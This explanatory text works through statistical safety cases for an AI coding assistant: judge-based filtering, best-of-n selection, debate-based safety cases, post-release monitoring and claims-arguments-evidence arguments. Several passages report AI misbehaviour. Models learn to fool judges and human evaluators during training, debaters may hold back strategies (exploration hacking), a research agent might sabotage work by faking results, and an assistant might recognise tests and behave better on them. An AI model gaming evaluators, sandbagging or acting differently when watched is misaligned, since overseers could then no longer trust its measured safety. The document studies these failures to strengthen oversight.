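### The failure rate after filtering

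Of the 10,000 tasks in the first section's table, 100 contain a serious defect. The judge flags 90 of these and 396 acceptable tasks. If the company blocks all 486, it releases 9,514 tasks, of which 10 are defective. The failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. In general,

failure rate among released outputs = (1 − sensitivity) × failure rate ÷ (1 − flagged rate).

With the same 4% false positive rate, the result depends heavily on sensitivity:

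| Sensitivity | Defective tasks released | All tasks released | Failure rate among released tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | 1 | 9,505 | 0.01% |
| **90%** | 10 | 9,514 | 0.11% |
| **80%** | 20 | 9,524 | 0.21% |
| **50%** | 50 | 9,554 | 0.52% |

When the judge only measured the system, its false positive rate caused nearly all the uncertainty. When the judge is used as a filter, that rate mostly determines how many tasks it blocks. Over 1,000,000 tasks, the judge would block about 48,600, of which 39,600 are acceptable. If people check each blocked task before the customer gets it, they would have to read about 540 a day for three months.

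The company also needs evidence for the new rate. The filtering judge can't provide it because it has already passed every released task, so reviewers have to read a random sample of those tasks. In the sorted review described earlier, they found one failure among 1,028 tasks that the judge had passed, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.46%. To support a limit of 0.2%, they would need to read about 1,500 released tasks without finding a failure.

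### Judges that abstain

A judge that is unsure about a task could decline to give a verdict and leave the task to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Its judge decides whether a model has answered a factual question correctly. The method accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again, and the method accepts the second verdict only if the uncertainty is below a second threshold. If neither verdict qualifies, the judge abstains.

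To set the thresholds, the evaluator runs the judge on questions with known answers and counts the wrong verdicts among those the method would accept. The Clopper-Pearson method turns this count into an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong.

This limit applies to both kinds of mistake combined and does not cover questions on which the judge abstains. It limits the rate of wrong verdicts, not the failure rate among released outputs. For example, a judge that passes every output from a system with a 1% failure rate would meet a 5% limit without stopping any failures.

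The guarantee does imply a limit on released failures, since every missed failure is a wrong verdict:

failure rate among released outputs ≤ limit on wrong verdicts ÷ share of accepted verdicts that are passes.

If the limit is 5% and the judge passes 95% of outputs, at most 5.3% of released outputs are failures. That bound is too weak for the coding assistant. A more direct method would be to count failures only among the tasks that the judge confidently passes, and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to that count.

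Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The average share of wrong verdicts stayed within the limit in every combination. Web search often let the judge give verdicts on many more questions. With a 20% limit, one judge gave verdicts on 82% of the questions in one benchmark when it could search, up from 7% without it. But with a 5% limit, the strictest tested, no judge in the main experiments gave verdicts on more than 21% of the questions in any benchmark. At that limit, a different uncertainty score, trained to predict whether the verdict is correct, let one judge give verdicts on 71% of the questions in one benchmark, but no more than 2% in any of the other three.

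The proof assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same source as the later ones, and that the task, the judge and the model being judged stay the same. It also assumes that the thresholds are fixed in advance, but the main experiments searched the calibration data for the thresholds that allowed the most verdicts. A corrected version accounts for this search, but it reduced the 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues point out that this correction is much stricter than necessary. The company could instead choose thresholds on one set of labels and compute the bound on another.

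### Picking the output the judge likes best

A filter often sends rejected work back for another attempt. Suppose every attempt at a difficult task contains a defect, and the judge has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. If the assistant keeps trying until the judge passes its code, it has a 65% chance of delivering a defect within ten attempts.

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. The assistant writes n versions of the code for each task, and the company delivers the one with the highest score from the judge. The judge in the running example misses defects in 0.1% of versions. Suppose those defective versions look so polished that the judge scores them above any acceptable code. The company then delivers a defect whenever at least one of the n versions is of this kind, so for more than a few versions

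failure rate ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

| Versions per task | Selected code the judge would flag | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4.86% | 1.0% |
| **2** | 0.24% | 0.2% |
| **4** | Almost none | 0.4% |
| **16** | Almost none | 1.6% |
| **64** | Almost none | 6.2% |

Selection helps at first because it removes the defects that the judge can detect, but it then begins to favour defects that the judge misses. With 21 versions per task, the failure rate passes 2% and the company's claim is false, although the judge detects almost no defects.

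The judge's sensitivity was 90% on ordinary output, but it is close to zero on the selected code, because nearly every remaining failure there is one the judge misses. If the judge scored the missed defects no higher than acceptable code, the failure rate would stay at about 0.1% however many versions the assistant wrote.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that training a model and repeatedly revising its prompt can exploit a judge's mistakes, just as selection can. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser found that a judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of those words, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

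### What happens when a model trains against a judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect in training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school maths questions and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training then made it more likely to produce the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. If wrong answers count as failures, the judge's sensitivity fell from 35% to 9%, and its false positive rate stayed at about 4%. An evaluator who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the error rates measured before training would have estimated a failure rate of about 8%, when the true rate was 80%.

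Judges that had played no part in the training also missed more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B (the trained model's own judge)** | 35% | 9% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 43% | 23% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 52% | 43% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 24% | 8% |
| **Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if any one objects** | 56% | 45% |

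When the model was trained against all three judges at once, it learned to satisfy them together, and the panel's sensitivity fell from 59% to 27%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, caught 44% of wrong answers before this training and 15% after.

Selection alone had a similar effect on programming problems. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 120 problems and pick the one it judged best. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests grew from 20 percentage points with one solution per problem to 59 points with 16. The share of solutions that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

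These are small models, and the largest gap came from a set-up that discouraged them from writing out their reasoning. When they could reason before answering, far more of their answers were correct and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Training also doesn't always produce the effect, which appeared in three of five runs with a Gemma model.

Zhou also found a fix for some tasks. When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the model's, it caught 99% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% when it was only told to recompute the answer. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On the programming problems, this method reduced the gap for a larger judge from 38 points to 23, but made the smallest judge slightly worse. The method also works best when there is a single final answer to compare, and two safe programs can look completely different.

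### Checking the system after training

If the company trains or selects with a judge, it needs evidence from a source that the training could not exploit. Switching to another AI model may not be enough, because Zhou's trained model also fooled judges from other families. A better check would work differently, for example by running the finished code and attacking it.

The company should also have people label a random sample of the final version's output, and keep those labels out of training, selection and prompt revision. If the version fails and the company changes it, the next version needs a new sample. Otherwise the engineers could gradually fit the assistant to the test, even without meaning to.

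People can be fooled as well. Zhou cites 2025 work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them. Reviewers who test the code will be harder to fool than those who only read it.

The same problem can arise when engineers tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes engineers adjusting a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, it agreed only 52% of the time. The labels used to tune a judge therefore shouldn't also be used to estimate its published error rates.

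### A safety case based on debate

For some tasks, reviewers may be unable to recognise a bad answer however carefully they look. Debate is a training method proposed for such tasks. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a false answer will lose because the opponent can point out its flaws.

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched how a developer might build a safety case on this idea. They imagined the AI research agent discussed earlier, which is slightly better than people at research but might sabotage its developer's work, for example by faking results. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper.

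The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| **Training succeeded** | Each debater has nearly found its best strategy, given how the other one plays |
| **Good debating means correct answers** | Debaters this good give wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases |
| **The system stays accurate in use** | The error rate in deployment does not rise above ε, which is somewhat higher than ε′ |
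| **The remaining errors are tolerable** | An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome |

The first claim would fail if the model held back during training. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument because using it would earn a reward and make the model use it more often. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One possible test is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that it was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

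The second claim has a separate problem with obfuscated arguments, where a debater might make a long, false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. The sketch relies on a newer form of debate in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. This form works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show that.

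### Low stakes and online training

The third claim relies on online training, meaning that training continues during deployment. Debates assess every answer and action, and the developer retrains the model at regular intervals with the same kind of reward. If new kinds of question make the model perform worse, or it starts to behave differently after release, retraining should correct the problem.

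Some harm can happen before the next retraining, so the deployment has to be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of this from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions between retrainings, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake. If one coding task could do at most $500 of damage and the company retrained the assistant every 2,000 tasks, ρ × k would be $1 million. If a task could leak a customer's entire database, ρ would be so much larger that no realistic retraining schedule could keep ρ × k small.

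Under these conditions, the developer can bound the regret, which is how much worse the results are than those of a fully aligned system. Over T decisions, the bound grows in proportion to

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

The first term comes from the delay before each retraining. If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, this term rises only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. The second term comes from the errors that remain after successful training. This term rises in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss from these errors never falls. More frequent retraining reduces k, but it can't reduce ε′ if the judge keeps rewarding the same wrong answers.

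The sketch adds a stricter check for the finished paper. A separate version of the model debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result, the chance that three debates would all miss it would be 1 in 1,000. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, all three could miss it.

### Where the judge's errors enter

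The judge's accuracy matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out in training. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, honest answers still win 90% of the time, so training still rewards honesty. But if the judge is always wrong about one kind of question, dishonest answers to those questions always win, and the model learns to give them.

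Human judges would also be too slow to rule on every debate, so the sketch uses a model that predicts what they would say. The developer then has to limit systematic error in both the human judgement and the model that simulates it. If people were consistently wrong on 2% of the questions and the model differed from them on another 1%, up to 3% of the verdicts could be wrong.

The developer has to measure these errors on the questions that trained debaters choose, not just on a random sample. A debate usually narrows to one small part of the argument, and the judge rules only on that part. A dishonest debater therefore has an incentive to steer towards a part that the judge will get wrong.

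To measure human error, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding trial debates in fields such as maths, where the developer can compare verdicts with the right answers. They don't know how low the error would need to be. Another worry is that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement or collude with the system in training.

They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. The argument also covers only low-stakes deployments. If a few errors could be catastrophic, online training would come too late, and the third and fourth claims would fail. They think better debate methods and exploration guarantees could make the argument much stronger.

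### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and tested it on a simple image task, where debaters revealed information to a judge who couldn't see the whole image. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the later results as mixed. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The benefit was weaker when the judge could read the text too, which suggests part of it came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. A broader study in 2024 found smaller gains on maths, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information.

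Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. A stronger adviser can lower accuracy further. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

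Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, another copy argued for or against it, and a weaker model judged. The judges' scores gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by always agreeing. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, with no clear difference for the other two. In those three pairs, debate helped judges catch 7 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, with little change in false alarms.

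In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. Once a critic joined in, this fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's argument. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that one round of criticism gave almost all the benefit, so a developer could save money by skipping later rounds.

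*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The sample deliberately included many people who began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no clear difference.

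This is a real improvement, but random guessing would give 50%. A judge with equal error rates and an accuracy of 57.6% has a J of only about 0.15. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support that claim (p = 1.0).

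AI judges started out much more accurate and gained less. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy.

The safety case requires training a model on the judges' verdicts, and none of these experiments did that. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that used debate in training. In one, there was less exploitation of the reward than with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, accuracy on maths problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

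### Questions that nobody can check

These experiments need questions with known answers to score the judge. But developers would most like to use debate on questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is sound. Buhl and colleagues list this difference as a reason their evidence might fail, because people who judge well on maths may judge badly elsewhere and may have unnoticed biases.

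Checkable questions are also easier to judge. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can run the program on that input. But if the critic says that an experiment has a hidden flaw, the judge may have only the two sides' arguments to rely on, and the more persuasive side may be wrong.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might still help by breaking a vague judgement into smaller claims that the judge can check one at a time. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only code and logic. Buhl and colleagues would limit the system to subjects where they expect less human bias and exclude questions of value. They also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

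Another approach is to give non-experts questions that experts can answer, then use the experts' answers to check whether debate helps people judge work beyond their own ability. This is closer to the real problem than a maths test, but it can't show what happens when the experts don't know the answer either.

The coding assistant is a mixed case because a critic can prove that code has a security defect by carrying out a successful attack, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove that the code is safe. The judge therefore still has to decide how strongly a critic's failure to find an attack suggests that the code is safe. The company can estimate this by testing the critic on planted defects, as described earlier for the judge.

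## Keeping the claim valid after release

The company's bound applies to version 1.0 as its first users worked with it during the staged release. After the full release, programmers learn what the assistant does well and give it harder work, and new customers bring other kinds of code. The company rewrites the assistant's instructions, connects it to new tools and eventually replaces the model. If the judge runs on another company's model, that company may update it without notice. The old calculation is still right about the tasks it covered, but the tasks in the claim gradually become less like them.

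### A continuing sample

The company can keep its evidence current by sampling throughout the three months. Suppose it draws 200 completed tasks at random each week, and reviewers label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, giving 2,600 labels over 13 weeks. The judge marks the same tasks, so the company can track the failure rate and the judge's errors separately. At a 1% failure rate, the sample will contain about 2,574 acceptable tasks, enough to track the false positive rate, but only about 26 failures, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

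Online platforms already measure failures in live use this way. In April 2021, YouTube began publishing its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Reviewers label a sample of videos, so the figure includes violations that the automatic filters missed. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%. YouTube warned that it may rise temporarily after a rule change, while its systems learn to catch the newly banned videos.

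A simple random sample would need about 650,000 views to give a 95% interval that narrow. Reviewers' mistakes also matter more at such low rates. If reviewers marked one in every 1,000 acceptable views as unacceptable, those errors would account for more than half of the reported figure.

### Thirteen looks at the data

With new labels arriving every week, the company will want to test its claim every week. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 2%, and each weekly test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in 13 weeks is

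1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each test uses all the labels collected so far, the tests overlap, so the chance of a false alarm is lower, but it is still well above 5%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with an ordinary bound meant to fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked once, but its error rate quickly rose above 10% when they checked repeatedly as data came in.

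### A bound that holds at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each look, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. The company can therefore look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. One way to build a confidence sequence is to keep a running score of the evidence against each possible failure rate p:

evidence against p = product over the labelled tasks of [1 + λ × (p − z)],

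where z is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable task. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain scores of this kind as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that each task will be acceptable, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were p. The number λ sets the size of the bet, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the label. If the true rate is p or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this limit in 1939.

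For the 2% limit, the company sets λ to 0.51, which makes the evidence grow fastest if the true rate is 1%. Each acceptable task then multiplies the evidence by 1.0102, and each failure roughly halves it. In the first week, reviewers find two failures among 200 tasks, so the evidence against 2% becomes

1.0102^198 × 0.5002^2 ≈ 1.9.

When the evidence against a 2% rate reaches 20, the company can reject that rate and every higher one. At any look, the upper bound is the rate against which the evidence is exactly 20.

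| Week | Tasks reviewed so far | Failures so far | Evidence against 2% | Confidence sequence | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 200 | 2 | 1.9 | 4.34% | 3.11% |
| **2** | 400 | 3 | 7.0 | 2.51% | 1.93% |
| **3** | 600 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.37% | 1.96% |
| **4** | 800 | 7 | 24.5 | 1.95% | 1.64% |
| **13** | 2,600 | 26 | 3,300 | 1.61% | 1.38% |

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only if it is computed once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A company that checked it every week would have announced success in week 2, but the confidence sequence supports the claim only from week 4.

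The confidence sequence's margin above the measured failure rate is wider than the Clopper-Pearson margin, by about 40% in week 4 and about 60% in week 13. Dividing the 5% equally among 13 Clopper-Pearson bounds would give 2.18% in week 4 and 1.64% in week 13, both slightly worse than the confidence sequence's bounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that their betting bound was tighter than ordinary bounds corrected for repeated looks.

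This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which is doubtful after release. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence for a changing rate, which bounds the average rate so far. That suits a claim about a three-month total, but the average can stay low even when the rate has recently risen. If the assistant failed on 1% of tasks for ten weeks and 4% for the last three, the average would be 1.7%.

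### Detecting a harmful rise

The company also needs an alarm for when the failure rate goes above the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed one that sounds when a lower bound on the live failure rate exceeds an upper bound on the rate before release, plus a tolerance chosen in advance. Harmless changes shouldn't set it off. In one test, they gave distorted images to a network trained to read clean handwritten digits. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently harmed the network's accuracy enough to raise the alarm.

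The coding assistant's limit is fixed at 2%, so the company can use the betting score with the sign reversed, multiplying by 1 + λ × (z − 0.02). With λ at 1.02, each failure doubles the evidence and each acceptable task reduces it by about 2%. If an update raises the failure rate to 4%, a test started at that moment will reach 20 after about 380 labels, which takes roughly two weeks. By then customers will have received about 6,000 tasks with serious defects.

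A test that has been running since release will detect the rise more slowly, because evidence from the earlier good weeks offsets the evidence of the rise. After four weeks at 1%, detection would take nearly nine weeks. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent labels, though this may cause more false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, starting new tests repeatedly. If the company starts a test every week at the 5% level, false alarms will be at least 20 weeks apart on average, but the chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%.

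*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is shorter for larger rises. A small rise just above the limit could therefore last for the whole three months without an alarm. These guarantees limit false alarms but not missed rises, so the company needs the upper bound to show that its claim holds, even if there has been no alarm.

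An AI judge can slightly speed up the detection of harmful shifts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined human labels with a judge's labels, using the same correction as PPI++. In one experiment, a small language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled questions for the judge. The model's error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 without a judge, 500 with one judge, and 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a company that wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

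### Late and missing labels

Timans and colleagues assume that the true label arrives right after each decision, but careful security review takes longer. If reviewers are two weeks behind, the company will discover the rise to 4% after about four weeks instead of two, and by then about 12,000 defective tasks will have reached customers. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or in batches without losing the false-alarm guarantee, but defective tasks still reach customers while the labels are pending.

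Missing labels can be worse, because the missing tasks may not be typical. Suppose eight of the 800 tasks reviewed by week 4 (1%) have no label, because customers deleted the code or refused access, and reviewers found the same seven failures among the rest. If the company cautiously counts the eight as failures, the evidence against 2% falls from 24.5 to about 0.09, which is too little to support the claim.

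Some monitoring methods use no labels from deployment. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives guarantees for one such method, but they depend on assumptions about how the data changes. Zhang and colleagues tested a label-free monitor on images that gradually became noisier. It raised no alarm during the experiment, while their own method raised one about 160 steps after the error rate crossed the limit. In a safety case, label-free monitoring is better used as a prompt to review more tasks than as evidence about the failure rate.

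### Has the assistant changed, or the judge?

If the flagged rate rises or falls, the company needs to know whether the assistant or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors, and regularly running the current judge on them. Changes in the assistant can't affect these old outputs, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

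Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, using a confidence-sequence-style test. One experiment replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one check for every five new items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. An ordinary test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

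Too few anchors can also lead the company to blame the wrong component. When Li simulated a harsher judge with the smaller anchor set, the monitor attributed the apparent drop in quality to the system in 48 of 60 chatbot runs, because the drop set off the main alarm before the anchors showed that the judge was the cause.

For the coding assistant, the company can rerun the judge every week on its 1,500 known acceptable outputs, which needs no new human labels. If the judge now flags 45 of them instead of 60, its false positive rate has fallen from 4% to 3%, and the old correction would understate the failure rate. But this check detects only changes in the judge itself. The same judge may make different mistakes on code from a new version of the assistant, as Fiedler found with two models' answers, so the company still needs labels on current tasks.

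### Replacing the model

A new version of the system needs its own evidence before the claim can be applied to it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a test for whether an update is better than, worse than or within a chosen tolerance of the old version. The test labels one prompt at a time, stops when the evidence is conclusive, and limits the chance of a wrong decision no matter when it stops. Prompts that get the same final answer from both versions don't need labels.

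The judge helps choose which prompts people label. Concentrating on prompts where the judge is unsure is risky, because prompts where it is confident then have a low chance of selection and get a large weight if selected. One confident mistake by the judge could change the result substantially, so the test's bets must stay small even if no such mistake occurs. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a minimum chance of selection for each prompt, based on how badly the judge could be wrong about it. Their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two question-answering datasets.

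Declines that are each within the agreed tolerance can add up over several updates. If each of four updates makes the assistant 0.3 percentage points worse, the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.2%. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a limit on the total decline. It also recommends dividing the allowed chance of a false pass among releases in advance. A company that plans five releases could allow a 1% chance for each, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%.

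### Conditions for withdrawing the claim

The company should write down before release what would make it withdraw the claim. Otherwise, managers will have to decide while customers are waiting and a withdrawal would be embarrassing. For the coding assistant, the conditions might be:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| **The alarm test reaches 20** | Withdraws the claim immediately, then investigates |
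| **The upper bound is still 2% or more after eight weeks** | Lets the claim lapse, even if no alarm has sounded |
| **The model, tools or permissions change** | Limits the claim to the old version and starts a new sample |
| **The anchors show that the judge has changed** | Stops using figures based on the judge until it has new calibration labels, but continues the human count |
| **Sampled tasks have no label** | Counts them as failures |
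| **More than 0.5% of tasks are of an untested kind** | Excludes those tasks from the claim or tests them |

The eight-week deadline puts the burden of proof on the company. A system with a 1% failure rate would need about five weeks on average to bring the bound below 2%, so most good systems would meet the deadline, though one might miss it by chance. Until then, the claim rests on pre-release evidence. The judge's calibration can also stop being valid, so Landesberg and Narayan would repeat their check of it for each period or group of users.

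Each condition also needs a named person with the authority to act on it and a fallback that already works. The company could return customers to an earlier version whose claim still holds, or let the assistant suggest code but require a person to review it before the assistant returns it as finished, much as RobotCorp restricts its agent after any change.

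## Writing the argument and its assumptions

The company behind the coding assistant now has an upper bound, a monitoring plan and conditions for withdrawing its claim. Whoever approves the release also needs the reasoning that connects them, laid out so that a critic can identify any weak step.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a record or some other document. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Authors usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

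*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the notation to a case that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Its arguments mostly take one of three forms. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, and evidence incorporation links a claim directly to data.

Each step also needs a side-claim stating why the step is valid. In one illustration, a developer detects a new kind of attack within one day, revises its safety case within five days and takes the system offline within one more day. These limits add up to seven days only if no time passes between the stages. Stating this assumption as a side-claim lets a reader challenge it.

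A defeater is a challenge to a safety case, and it can target the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. If a second review of the coding assistant found 60 failures in the same 2,000 tasks, it would contradict the claim itself. Proof that reviewers had skipped the longest files would weaken the evidence. Proof that the volunteers had asked for unusually easy code would leave the evidence intact, but the test results would no longer support a claim about the deployed assistant.

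Some safety cases leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published CAE case for supporting a claim of "no risk" from novel cyberattacks with evidence alone. The coding assistant's case would have the same gap if it contained only the claim that the failure rate is below 2% and the evidence that reviewers found 20 failures in 2,000 tasks. The evidence supports the claim only if the company drew the tasks at random and the reviewers labelled them correctly.

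### The coding assistant's case

A short version of the company's case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** version 1.0 is safe enough for business customers to use for three months | The three claims below | Serious security defects are the harm that matters most, and all three claims use the same version, unit and definition of failure |
| **Statistical claim:** the failure rate in the staged release is at most 1.45%, at 95% confidence | 20 failures in 2,000 tasks | The company drew the tasks at random, and reviewers labelled them correctly |
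| **Deployment claim:** the failure rate over 1,000,000 tasks will be below 2% | A comparison of customers' requests with the volunteers', then weekly samples | The differences between test and deployment add less than 0.55 percentage points |
| **Tolerability claim:** a rate below 2% leads to an average of at most 50 exploited defects, which customers accept | Customers' code-review records, attack records and a written agreement | Customers' reviewers still catch nine serious defects in ten |

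The statistical claim uses the direct human count, so nobody has to defend the judge's error rates. The deployment claim is the weakest on the day of release because the weekly samples don't exist yet.

A complete safety case needs more than these claims. Feakins and colleagues give an example that covers development, deployment and the period after release, with evidence for each. The coding assistant's case would need a similar branch on how the company chose its training data and which safeguards it considered.

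Readers also need access to the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone would need to check a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", including the prompts, the judge's protocol, the scoring rubric and the exact model version. The paper reports that developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions to raters.

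The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but the coding assistant raises the same problem because its evidence contains customers' private code. The proposal would let approved auditors examine sensitive material in confidence. If even that were impossible, the result could be mentioned as background but could not be used to justify a release. So before the company draws the sample, it should get permission for outside auditors to read the sampled tasks.

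### What happens when an assumption fails

The bound of 1.45% is 0.55 percentage points below the limit. For each assumption, the company can work out how much of that margin a plausible mistake would use up.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Defeater | Upper bound if the defeater is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reference labels** | Two reviewers working separately, with planted defects among their tasks | Reviewers miss a fifth of failures | 1.8% |
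| **Known sampling probabilities** | The selection program and a count of tasks missing from the log | A fifth of tasks never reached the log, and 6% of those fail | 2.4% |
| **Independent tasks, or a stated allowance for clustering** | Failures grouped by user and customer | The sample has ten tasks from each of 200 programmers, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1.7% |
| **Stable judge errors** | New labels on current output | The judge's false positive rate falls from 4% to 3% | Still 1.45%, but an estimate corrected for the judge's errors would rise from 1.0% to 2.1% |
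| **Same system version** | Release records and a fixed model identifier | Two updates each add 0.3 points to the failure rate | 2.05% |
| **Same behaviour in test and use** | Sampling from real use, and blind comparison with a test environment | The assistant recognises half of the reviewed tasks as tests and makes no mistakes on them | 2.9% |
| **No tuning on the evaluation data** | Access records showing that engineers never saw the labels | The company tried five versions on these tasks and reported the best | 1.65% |
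| **Harm per failure** | Recent records of customers' code reviews | Customers catch eight serious defects in ten instead of nine | Still 1.45%, but the limit falls from 2% to 1% |

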